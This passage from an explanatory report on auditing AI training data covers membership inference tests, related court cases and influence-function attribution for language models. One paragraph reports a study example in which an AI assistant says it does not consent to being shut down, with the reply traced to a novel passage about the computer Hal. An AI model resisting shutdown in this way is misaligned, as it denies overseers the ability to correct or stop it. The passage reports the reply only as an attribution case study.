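score(*x*) = (1/*T*) × Σ log *P*(*x*ₜ | all earlier tokens).

If the score is above a threshold, the auditor flags the text as a member. This takes grey-box access to the probabilities.

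Some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them, so a standard legal disclaimer that was never in the training data can score higher than an unusual poem that was. Several methods try to correct for this. Min-K% averages the scores of only the least predictable tokens. The zlib ratio adjusts for how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. The strongest methods subtract the score given by a reference model, which is a similar model that did not train on the text.

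Suppose a test flags 5 percent of documents that were in the training data (members) and 1 percent of those that were not (non-members). Given 1,000 of each, it flags 50 members and 10 non-members, so 50 of the 60 flags are correct. This holds only if the auditor measured the 1 percent rate on non-members that resemble the disputed documents in subject, date, style and difficulty. If the test would flag 5 percent of comparable non-members, it would flag 50 of each, and a flag would not help the auditor tell members from non-members.

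The reliability of a test's flags also depends on the share of documents that are members, meaning they were in the training data. Suppose a test flags 5 percent of members and 1 percent of non-members. If only one document in 100 is a member, the test applied to 100,000 documents flags 50 members and 990 non-members, so about 95 percent of its flags are wrong.

### Benchmarks that measured dates and style

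Around 2023, researchers began reporting that membership inference worked on large language models. They rarely knew what was in the training data, so they used publication dates to build their test sets. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, treated Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 as members and pages on events after 2023 as non-members.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to tell members from non-members in eight such benchmarks without consulting any model. They outperformed the best published attack on all eight. The table gives the share of members detected on five of them.

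| Benchmark | False positive rate | Best attack using the model | Classifier that never saw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |

The classifiers were crude. For WikiMIA, one version used the latest date mentioned in the text and still beat the best attack, and a version that counted words did better. For arXiv papers, the researchers guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. Vocabulary can differ even between neighbouring months. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times more likely than February's to contain terms such as "GPT-4".

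These results don't prove that the published attacks detected only dates and style, since an attack could also pick up some real traces of training. A control experiment in *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to proving it. The researchers replaced WikiMIA's older pages with Wikipedia text that the model's developers had deliberately kept out of training. Neither group now contained any training text, yet Min-K% still separated the older text from the newer with an AUROC of 0.7. When they compared training text with held-out text from the same period, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

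### How strong tests do on larger models

The results may have been poor because researchers had used weak tests, as strong ones require many reference models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They used LiRA, which compares a text's score under the model in question with its scores under reference models trained with and without it. Most of their tests used 128 reference models.

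Under typical training conditions, with each text seen once, the AUROC stayed below 0.7, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Repetition raised the AUROC from 0.573 to 0.797 when a model with 140 million parameters trained on the same data ten times. Even among the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not.

Detection hasn't become much more accurate with larger models. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. Where they could, they matched texts from the training data with texts outside it on quality, date and vocabulary. The best attacks averaged an AUROC of 0.68, where guessing scores 0.5. Overall scores improved as the models grew from 1 to 13 billion parameters, then levelled off at 32 billion. Curated mathematics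 problems were much easier to detect than other text. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUROC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42, more than twice the best attacks' margin over guessing.

The most informative experiment so far also used one of these models. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, the 1-billion-parameter version. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched on source, length and how predictable they already were to the model, then inserted one randomly chosen document from each pair into the training data. The official model had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from these insertions, so it served as the comparison model that an auditor normally lacks.

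Most of their figures cover 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. Seeing a document once left a real trace. In 85.4 percent of pairs, the model's predictions improved more for the inserted document than for its partner. The trace was still too faint to identify individual documents: at a false positive rate of 1 percent, the main test found only 3.8 percent of members. That makes the value of a flag depend heavily on how common members are:

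| Members among the documents tested | Flagged documents that are members |
|---|---|
| 50% | 79% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 0.2% | 0.8% |

The best score that used no reference model reached an AUROC of only 0.566. Shi and colleagues did not match their documents on difficulty, so their higher figure may come partly from training documents that were easier to predict.

Some documents were easier to identify than these averages suggest. With a separate threshold for each type of text, the test caught 52 percent of posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange but 5.5 percent of arXiv papers. The share of arXiv papers detected rose with the number of copies, from 6 percent with one copy to 41 percent with four and 79 percent with eight, although each figure for repeated papers rests on only about 100 pairs. A newspaper would therefore have a better chance of detecting a story that many websites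 reprinted, but reprints cause another problem, described below.

### Pooling evidence from many documents

Disputes are usually about a collection, such as an author's books or a newspaper's archive. Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many texts. In the version by Maini and colleagues, the owner supplies texts that the developer may have used, along with comparable texts that were never public, such as unpublished drafts. A trusted third party with access to the model's probabilities then takes these steps:

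1. Divide both collections into two halves.
2. Compute many different membership scores for the texts in the first halves.
3. Fit a simple formula that learns which scores separate the disputed texts from the unpublished ones.
4. Apply the formula to the second halves, and test whether the average results differ by more than chance would produce.

The test was run with 1,000 text sequences on models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. The p-value was below 0.1 for every part of the Pile that the models had trained on, and above 0.5 in every comparison between two sets of unseen text. A threshold of 0.1 is lenient for accusing a developer of training on a dataset.

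Pooling works because the differences between individual documents tend to average out. Let *d* be the average difference within matched pairs, divided by its standard deviation. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, the auditor needs roughly

*n* = (2.49/*d*)²

pairs. In the OLMo experiment *d* was 0.71, so 13 pairs were enough, even though the same data could not identify most single documents. A reference model trained on the same data in a different order needed 14. With an earlier published version of the model as the reference, *d* fell to 0.27 and the test needed 87.

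These small numbers depend on good matching. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers outside the model's training data with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 percent of the time. The model had trained on other arXiv papers, which improved its predictions for the whole genre. Testing a larger collection makes this kind of wrong answer look more certain.

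Dataset inference also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) proposes a version that uses only the model's replies, although it may fail if the developer trained on less than half of the dataset being tested.

### The argument that membership inference proves nothing

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, object to the whole approach as evidence in a dispute. To persuade a judge, an author has to show that the result would be unlikely if the developer had not used the text. The relevant false positive rate is

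Pr( the test flags *x* | the developer trained the model without *x* ),

where the probability is over possible training runs. Measuring it requires models trained without *x*. For a commercial model, outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and could rarely afford to repeat the training if they did.

Testing other texts on the one available model does not measure the false positive rate for a particular article. Suppose that, because of chance events in training, half of all models that never saw the article would still predict it unusually well. The false positive rate for that article would be 50 percent, but an auditor who ran the test on a thousand other unseen articles might find no false positives.

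Researchers have proposed better comparison texts, but Zhang and colleagues criticize each. Articles from after the training cutoff differ from the suspected articles in date and subject. Articles from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but the developer may have stopped collecting from that newspaper a year earlier, in which case none of the suspected articles were in the training data. Developers also sometimes add material from after the cutoff, so articles assumed to be absent from the training data may be in it.

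Unpublished drafts seem more promising for comparison, but once a book is published, other web pages repeat details from the published version. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still predict the Harry Potter version better, because it had trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction about him. An auditor who compared the two versions would wrongly conclude that the novels were in the training data. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a book, which some authors have cited in lawsuits, is weak evidence that the developer used the book itself.

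Reprinted articles produce an even larger error. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 200 news stories that existed in several slightly different versions. For each story, they held one version out and trained models on others. A LiRA test designed for a 1 percent false positive rate labelled the held-out version as training data 99.7 percent of the time. Removing close duplicates and retraining didn't solve the problem, because the remaining versions were still similar enough to cause the error. Paraphrases had much less effect.

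Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had warned that an operator could use such errors to discredit an auditor in front of a judge. The auditor can avoid this by claiming only that the model trained on some version of the story. In the news experiment, the test was very good at detecting this, with an AUROC of 0.98. Such a finding would contradict an operator who said the model had never seen the story anywhere, but not one who said only that it had never copied the story from a particular newspaper's website.

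Zhang and colleagues' argument is strongest for commercial models whose data and methods are secret. For OLMo, researchers could train the missing comparison model, and a reference with a different random order did nearly as well as the ideal one. But that reference used the official data, which an outsider investigating a commercial model wouldn't have. The "cannot" in Zhang and colleagues' title is therefore fair for most of the companies that authors have sued, but too strong for a developer that publishes its data and methods.

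### Canaries and other random choices

Zhang and colleagues accept evidence that begins with a random choice, such as a canary, which is random, unique text that an owner plants in a dataset before publishing it. For example, a newspaper could write 1,000 random codes, pick one at random and hide it in the HTML of its web pages. An auditor later measures how well the model predicts each of the 1,000 codes. If the model never trained on the published code, that code is no more likely than any other to be the one it predicts best. The probability of that result is therefore at most 1/1,000, which is the p-value.

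More generally, if there are *N* equally likely variants and the published one ranks in the top *k*, the p-value is at most *k*/*N*. Auditors don't need to retrain the model, because only *k* variants can rank in the top *k* for any model. The calculation assumes that the choice of variant didn't affect anything else in the training data. A meaningless code that no reader notices should meet this condition, but a famous character's name does not, because other texts mention it.

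Auditors can't use canaries to test for an archive that went online without them. Web crawlers may also remove strings that look random. A model that saw a canary only once may not have memorized it well enough for it to rank near the top, so a poor rank is weak evidence that the developer left the dataset out.

Some datasets already contain strings that auditors can use for this test. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) point out that code repositories and discussion forums are full of hashes, shortened web links and cryptocurrency addresses. These strings are effectively random and follow known formats, so an auditor can generate as many fakes as needed. For each of 100 real identifiers in a dataset, the researchers generated 127 fakes and ranked all 128 by how strongly the model's responses suggested it had trained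 on them. If the model had not trained on the dataset, the real identifiers would be spread evenly through the rankings.

The test gave p-values below 0.01 for every training set the researchers tried from two public collections, the Pile and Dolma. For data the models had not trained on, the p-values ranged from 0.066 to 0.96. A small formatting mistake in the fakes, such as using capital letters where the real ones don't, can cause false positives. People also copy hashes and links from one site to another, so a positive result may not identify the site the developer collected them from.

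To watermark a text, its owner uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary randomly into two lists, then favours words from one list when producing the text. A model trained on enough of this text develops a slight preference for the same words, which an auditor with the key can test for. Zhang and colleagues report high-confidence detection when as little as 5 percent of the training text is watermarked. The method seems better suited to text that software writes or rewrites than to a reporter's own prose.

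### The order of a benchmark

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. A model trained on the questions and answers may score highly without being more capable, so claims that a benchmark was not in the training data matter commercially. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) tests such claims using the order of the questions.

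Many benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order. A model trained on the file may assign a higher probability to the published order than to other orders, but without that training it should not favor any order. The auditor calculates the probability the model gives to the whole file, then repeats the calculation for, say, 99 random shuffles of the questions. If the published order has a higher probability than all 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1/100.

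Comparing a benchmark's original order with shuffled versions removes the need to find comparable text, because every version contains the same questions. Oren and colleagues detected benchmarks of only 1,000 examples in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, including some that appeared only a few times in the training data. The test does not suit a benchmark that runs from easy questions to hard ones, because that order is not arbitrary. It can also miss a benchmark whose questions appeared in the training data separately or in a different order.

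### When a model reproduces the text

Long verbatim passages are the other evidence that Zhang and colleagues accept. If a model writes out three sentences of a news article word for word, coincidence is a poor explanation because the article could have continued in many other ways. They put the false positive rate at no more than about |*P*|/|*U*|, where |*P*| is the number of prompts the auditor tries and |*U*| is the number of equally plausible continuations. With 1,000 prompts and a billion continuations, the rate is at most about one in a million.

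Nobody can count the plausible continuations exactly, and they are never all equally likely, so the bound is more useful for choosing good evidence than as a p-value in court. A passage should be long and distinctive, and the auditor's request must not already contain it. A proverb, a standard contract clause or a list of consecutive numbers would prove very little.

Models reproduce much more of some texts than others. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 percent of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce short excerpts at least half the time. But they found that even the largest models had not memorised most of the books tested. Memorised excerpts show that the text was in the training data, but not which copy it came from, because fans quote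 the Harry Potter novels widely online.

A membership test can also correctly identify a training text that the model is very unlikely to reproduce. In the study by Hayes and colleagues, 713 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most highly were in the training data, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them with meaningful probability. They estimated that the easiest one would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

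### Evidence in court

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court used much the same reasoning about coincidence when it ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a music rights society, over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple requests. The court held that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance, and that memorised lyrics inside a model count as copies under copyright law.

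In *Kadrey v. Meta*, an American case brought by a group of authors, Meta did not dispute that it had trained Llama on their books. But the judge noted in June 2025 that even methods designed to draw out training text could not get Llama to produce more than 50 words of any of them, so an auditor relying on reproduction alone would have found almost no evidence of the training.

Internal records can settle such questions without any test of the model. *Bartz v. Anthropic*, also decided in June 2025, depended on what the company had downloaded and kept, including more than seven million pirated books. The authors who sued did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their work. The judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

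Claimants can also ask to inspect training data and users' conversations with the model, which few auditors outside a lawsuit could obtain. In the *New York Times*'s lawsuit, OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search its training data on computers OpenAI provided. In January 2026 a judge upheld an order for the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, which the claimants can search for reproduced articles.

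### Why a failed test does not show absence

The earlier test, which flags 5 percent of members and 1 percent of non-members, leaves 95 percent of members and 99 percent of non-members unflagged. The lack of a flag is therefore only weak evidence that the developer did not use a document. An auditor who initially put the probability of use at 50 percent should lower it only to about 49 percent.

The traces a document leaves in a model also fade as training continues. Banaei and colleagues tracked how much better the model predicted each document after training on it. Documents from the earliest part of the training stage kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect by the end. The later training that turns a model into a chatbot preserved 89 percent of the average effect. Operators therefore can't assume that this later training removes the evidence, though the evidence may never have been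 strong enough for an auditor to find.

A clean result from a good test of a whole collection is more useful. If the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting use and a 5 percent false positive rate, a clean result lowers the probability that the developer used the collection from 50 percent to about 17 percent. This assumes well-matched texts, a close reference model and a developer that used either the whole collection or none of it. If the developer used only a few of the documents, the chance of detection could be much lower.

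Rossi and colleagues therefore do not count a high p-value as evidence that the developer left the dataset out. To support a claim of absence, an operator has to offer other evidence, such as a complete record of the training files or a cryptographic proof of exclusion like the one that Liu and Sharma (2026) propose in *Training Witnesses*.

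## Tracing outputs to training examples with influence functions and related methods

Training data attribution is meant to estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a particular output. It is relevant when, for example, a newspaper and an operator agree that the newspaper's archive was in the training data but disagree about whether it affected the model's answers. The newspaper might want a share of the revenue from answers that drew on its reporting, and the operator might reply that the model would have given the same answers anyway. Membership inference can't settle this dispute, because a model can be trained on an article that has no noticeable effect on a given answer.

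The ideal measure is leave-one-out influence, which is how much the output changes when the model is retrained without one training example. For a language model, this is usually the change in the log probability of a given answer, as in context attribution. But here each comparison requires a new training run, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the result without retraining.

### The influence-function formula

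Statisticians developed the influence function in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. The method estimates how a model would change if one example counted for slightly less in training, then extrapolates to the effect of deleting that example.

The loss *L*(*z*, *θ*) measures how badly a model with parameters *θ* does on example *z*. Its gradient, ∇*L*, lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The Hessian, *H*, is a table showing how fast each entry in the gradient of the average loss changes as each parameter changes, so it measures curvature. The derivation has four steps:

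1. Training finds the parameters that minimise the average loss over *N* examples. At that point, the gradient of the average loss is zero.
2. Make example *z* count for less by a small amount *ε*. The gradient at the old parameters is now −*ε*∇*L*(*z*, *θ*), so they are no longer the best ones.
3. Moving the parameters by a small amount Δ changes the gradient by about *H*Δ. To bring it back to zero, *H*Δ has to equal *ε*∇*L*(*z*, *θ*), so Δ = *εH*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, *θ*).
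4. Removing the example completely corresponds to *ε* = 1/*N*. Multiplying by the gradient of the output *f* gives the estimated change in that output:

change in *f* ≈ (1/*N*) × ∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*).

A training example has a large influence on an output if training on it shifts parameters that the output is sensitive to and the rest of the data only weakly constrains those parameters.

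The mean of 2, 4, 6 and 8 is a simple test of the formula. It can be treated as a model with one parameter, *θ*, and a loss of ½(*θ* − *x*)² for each number *x*. The best *θ* is the mean, 5. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the number 8 is 5 − 8 = −3. For the change in the mean when 8 is removed, the formula gives ¼ × (−3), or −0.75. The mean of 2, 4 and 6 is 4, so the true change is −1. The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature for all four numbers, when only three remain. For a mean, the estimate is always (*N* − 1)/*N* of the true change, so with a million numbers it would be almost exact.

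### Why the estimate weakens for deep networks

A mean has a single best value, so recalculating it gives the same answer. Retraining a deep network may produce different parameters, because its loss is non-convex and many settings can fit the data about equally well. The result also depends on the random starting point and the order of the examples. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so the gradient in the first step isn't zero. The Hessian for a model with 52 billion parameters would also have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries.

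Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much these problems matter. They trained several networks to recognise handwritten digits, removed 20 training images one at a time, and compared the formula's predictions with three definitions of the correct answer. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

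| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the finished model | Small adjustment to the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The procedure in the last column starts with the finished model and makes it fit the removed image less well, while penalising changes to its other predictions and large changes to its parameters. Bae and colleagues call the result the proximal Bregman response function. They argue that influence functions are "giving accurate answers to a different question" from the one people thought they were asking. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) similarly found that the formula predicts the effect of a short period of fine-tuning, and that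 it becomes less accurate as training continues.

Answering the different question is enough for some purposes. Bae and colleagues used the answers to find mislabelled examples, and they point out that retraining an unfinished model also captures the effect of training for longer, which has nothing to do with the removed example. But a newspaper that wants to know how the model would have turned out without its article needs the result of retraining from scratch, and the correlations with that result are close to zero. This evidence is weak because, with 20 removals, a correlation of up to about 0.4 in either direction could easily be chance.

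### Testing attribution against retraining

Removing one example usually changes too little to measure reliably, so later tests remove many at once. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced what is now the standard measure, the linear datamodeling score:

1. Pick 100 random halves of the training data and train five models on each.
2. Average the five models' outputs for a given test case.
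3. Predict the output for each half by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, and average it over many test cases.

TRAK assumes that the network's output is a linear function of its parameters. This reduces the problem to logistic regression, for which there is already a good formula for estimating the effect of leaving out one training example. TRAK compresses the gradients with random projections, applies a simplified version of that formula, and averages the results over several models trained on random parts of the data. The auditor therefore needs the training data, access to gradients and normally the means to train those models.

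The table compares it with the 2017 version of influence functions and with datamodels, a method that trains thousands of models on random subsets of the training data and fits a formula to the results. The times are for a single A100, a chip widely used for AI.

| Task | TRAK | Influence functions | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.271 in 20 minutes | 0.037 in 20,000 minutes | 0.199 in 2,500 minutes |
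| QNLI (matching questions to answers) | 0.416 in 640 minutes | 0.114 in 18,000 minutes | 0.344 in 176,000 minutes |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) | 0.188 in 2,920 minutes | 0.037 in over 100,000 minutes | 0.145 in 525,000 minutes |

TRAK clearly gave better results for the computing it used, although datamodels can outperform it with enough computing. But a correlation of 0.27 is still weak, and an auditor who relied on it would often rank two subsets in the wrong order.

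Some of that weakness comes from the test. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that randomness in training pulls the score towards zero. For an ordinary correlation,

measured score = noise-free score / √(1 + *λ*/*R*),

where *R* is the number of models trained on each subset and *λ* is the variance due to training randomness divided by the variance due to the choice of data. On CIFAR-10 they estimated *λ* at 3.43, so chance events in training affected the outputs more than the choice of data did. With five models per subset, this would reduce a true score of 0.35 to about 0.27. On QNLI *λ* was only 0.19 and the reduction is about 2 percent. By estimating the noise and correcting for it, Vary and colleagues reproduced the usual five-model score with two to five times fewer training runs.

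Adding up individual scores can also mispredict the effect of removing several training examples together, even if each score is measured accurately. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) illustrates this with four groups of training data that can partly replace one another. Suppose a model answers a question about a merger correctly if it has trained on at least one of two articles naming the companies and at least one of two articles giving the date. Leave-one-out influence, like other tests that remove one input at a time, gives all four articles a score of zero, because removing any one leaves another that supplies the same fact. If each article instead received a quarter of the credit, the scores would predict the same loss from removing both articles that name the companies as from removing one article of each kind, but only the first removal would spoil the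 answer.

Several articles in a newspaper's archive often cover the same event, so they can substitute for one another as training examples. The standard test removes random examples, which are less likely to be substitutes, so a method could do well on the test and still underestimate the effect of removing the whole archive.

### Influence functions on language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied the formula to four of Anthropic's models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. It used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices and a set of corrections. The same matrices and corrections work for every query, so they need computing only once per model.

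The method must still compute the gradient of every candidate training text. Doing this for the whole corpus would take about as much computation as training the model, so Grosse and colleagues processed dozens of questions together and searched only part of the corpus. For most experiments they scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or roughly 5 billion tokens. They may therefore have missed texts with more influence than any they found.

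In one example, an AI assistant replied that it did not consent to being shut down. For the model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential text was a passage from a novel in which a computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. A simple text search would probably have missed this passage because it shares few words with the reply.

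Influence was also spread widely. For the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent of total positive influence, depending on the question. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and a score of 0.1 means that adding another copy of the text would make the whole answer about 10 percent more probable. If answers typically depend on thousands of texts in this way, a single article will seldom have much influence on an answer, and disputes over payment should concern whole collections instead.

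Grosse and colleagues checked these scores against Bae and colleagues' small-adjustment measure, because comparing them with retraining would have taken too much computation. The results therefore share that measure's limits. The study also covered only the first stage of training, before the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot.

For a firmer check, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained smaller models with the same design as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They then retrained the models without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If a retrained model lost an ability, a good attribution method should rank the removed sentences highly.

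The results depended heavily on what the model had learned. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten training sentences contained the pattern. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was 30 percent in the largest model, although an ordinary text search found relevant sentences every time. For facts, the figure was at most 35 percent.

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the fact without stating it. For the model trained on Wikipedia, 66 percent named only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19 percent named both. Some were bare datelines such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." A dateline may have made the model more likely to write "Buenos Aires", but it would be unconvincing in court as the source of a statement about Argentina. Sindlinger and colleagues think their way of scaling the scores also gave very short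 texts too much weight.

The Wikipedia model got about 660 of the tested facts right. After it was retrained without the sentences that most directly supported those facts, it got 261 of them wrong but still got the other 60 percent right, presumably from other text or by good guesses. An article in the training data can therefore state a fact without affecting whether the model gets that fact right.

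### Following the training run

Influence functions use only the finished model, but its parameters result from a long sequence of updates. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates influence through the whole sequence. It fixes the starting point and the order of the data to make the run exactly repeatable, then works backwards from the output. At each training step, it calculates how a small change in the parameters would have altered the final output, and how much each example in that step contributed to such a change. Adding these contributions over all the steps gives the exact influence function for that run.

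Some attribution methods estimate how training examples affected one particular model, while older methods estimate their average effect over many possible training runs. The single-model estimate suits auditors, who usually want to know about the model the operator deployed. Fixing the training run also removes the random variation between runs that lowers other methods' scores.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 percent of the data, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual results on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for a fine-tuned Gemma-2B language model. The older methods scored about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed, because its straight-line extrapolation from the full dataset works only for small changes. These figures are not directly comparable with TRAK's published scores, which come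 from removing half of the data and averaging over random runs.

Explaining each output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. That took 15 minutes for the CIFAR-10 model, but it would be prohibitive for a thousand disputed answers from a large language model. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data, which many standard procedures don't do without modification.

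In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, retraining it 400 times and testing 50 outputs. MAGIC scored 0.983. SOURCE, which approximates the training run from a few saved versions of the model, scored 0.387. EK-FAC scored 0.257, and TrackStar, which compresses the gradients to handle large datasets, scored 0.184. The methods that work from the finished model alone scored far below MAGIC, and only those methods are available to an outsider who has downloaded a model such as Llama or Qwen without its training history.

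In a larger experiment, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 130 million tokens, mostly about biology, and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its score on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10 percent of tokens raised the model's loss on the test by 0.062, while removing a random 10 percent raised it by 0.003. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) applied a similar check to models trained from scratch, but for only four outputs.

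Nobody has run such tests on a full training run of a model the size of today's leading chatbots. Even *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), whose method is meant to make influence functions practical for large models, used GPT-2 for its comparison with retraining.

### Matching the text

OLMoTrace avoids these calculations by searching for the model's words in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built it for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. They indexed 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens by sorting every position in the text by the words that follow it, so a program can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most unusual ones and shows up to ten documents for each.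 This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

The search needs the complete training data but not the model's parameters. It can prove that a passage was in that data, which is better evidence than any membership test provides. It doesn't show that the passage affected the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes. If a model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the sentence will match some pages exactly, but the model might have written it even if any one of those pages had been missing from the training data.

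Exact matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that when the names in longer pieces of code had changed, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did. Methods that don't rely on exact wording have trouble with indirect queries. In *DataDignity* (2026), which covers nine language models, the best method put the source document in its top ten for 77 percent of plain queries and 44 percent of obfuscated ones, and every method did poorly on indirect ones.

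*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes tests like this, which measure whether a method finds a known supporting document, from tests that check a method's results against retraining. A high score on the first kind does not guarantee a high score on the second, because the model may have learned the same thing from many documents.

### How far an auditor can use attribution

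| Method | Access needed | Score against retraining | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC influence functions | Final parameters, gradients and candidate texts | 0.257 on GPT-2 | About as much as training, to search the whole corpus |
| TRAK | Training data, gradients and usually several retrained models | 0.19 to 0.42 on small models | Training 5 to 100 models |
| SOURCE | As for EK-FAC, plus saved versions from the training run | 0.387 on GPT-2 | Between EK-FAC and MAGIC |
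| MAGIC | Everything needed to repeat the training run exactly | 0.96 to 0.98 with little data removed | Three to five training runs per output |
| OLMoTrace | The output and the complete training text | Not tested | Seconds per answer, once indexed |

An auditor with black-box access can't use any of these methods on a commercial model, so the operator has to cooperate or a court has to order access. MAGIC is the most accurate method and requires the most access. It needs the original code, starting parameters and data order, which are also what an auditor needs to retrain the model without the disputed data.

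For small models, retraining is often better than attribution. An airline's demand forecasting model is far smaller than a language model, so the airline could train it several times with customers' purchase histories and several times without them. Several runs are needed because two models trained on the same data can differ considerably, as the CIFAR-10 results show. The auditor could then compare the fares directly, without having to justify an approximation. Attribution is more useful when retraining is too expensive, or when the auditor must decide which of a million examples to investigate first.

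Inaccurate influence scores are less of a problem for choosing what to investigate than for deciding who gets paid. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that the scores could lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) found that whoever calculates the scores can deliberately distort them, so an auditor should not rely on scores supplied by the operator.

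All these methods can score only the data that the auditor has. If an operator discloses nine collections and leaves out a tenth, the program will rank examples from only the nine. The ranking may not reveal that a more influential text is missing, and reprints or summaries of that text may receive high scores instead. A newspaper archive's absence from the top of the ranking therefore can't support an operator's claim that it never used the archive, unless the auditor has separate evidence that the list of training files is complete.

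## Examining logs and data records

Auditors have to rely largely on the operator's own records for evidence that a list of training files is complete. Records are also the main way to find out what a system looked up for a particular customer months earlier.

### Following one fare through the records

Suppose a logged-in customer asked the airline for a fare at 14:02 on 3 February 2027, and the engine quoted $214. The auditor would start with the request log, which records the route, the dates, the account number and anything the app added, such as location. The auditor would then use the quote's identification number to find the other records.

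Many companies keep a feature store, a database of values computed in advance for models to read, such as the number of flights a customer took in the past year. The store's access log shows which values an airline's pricing engine read at a given time. If the engine also called another service, such as one that reports competitors' fares, a tool-call log should list the call. For a chatbot, a retrieval log would list the documents or stored memories the system fetched.

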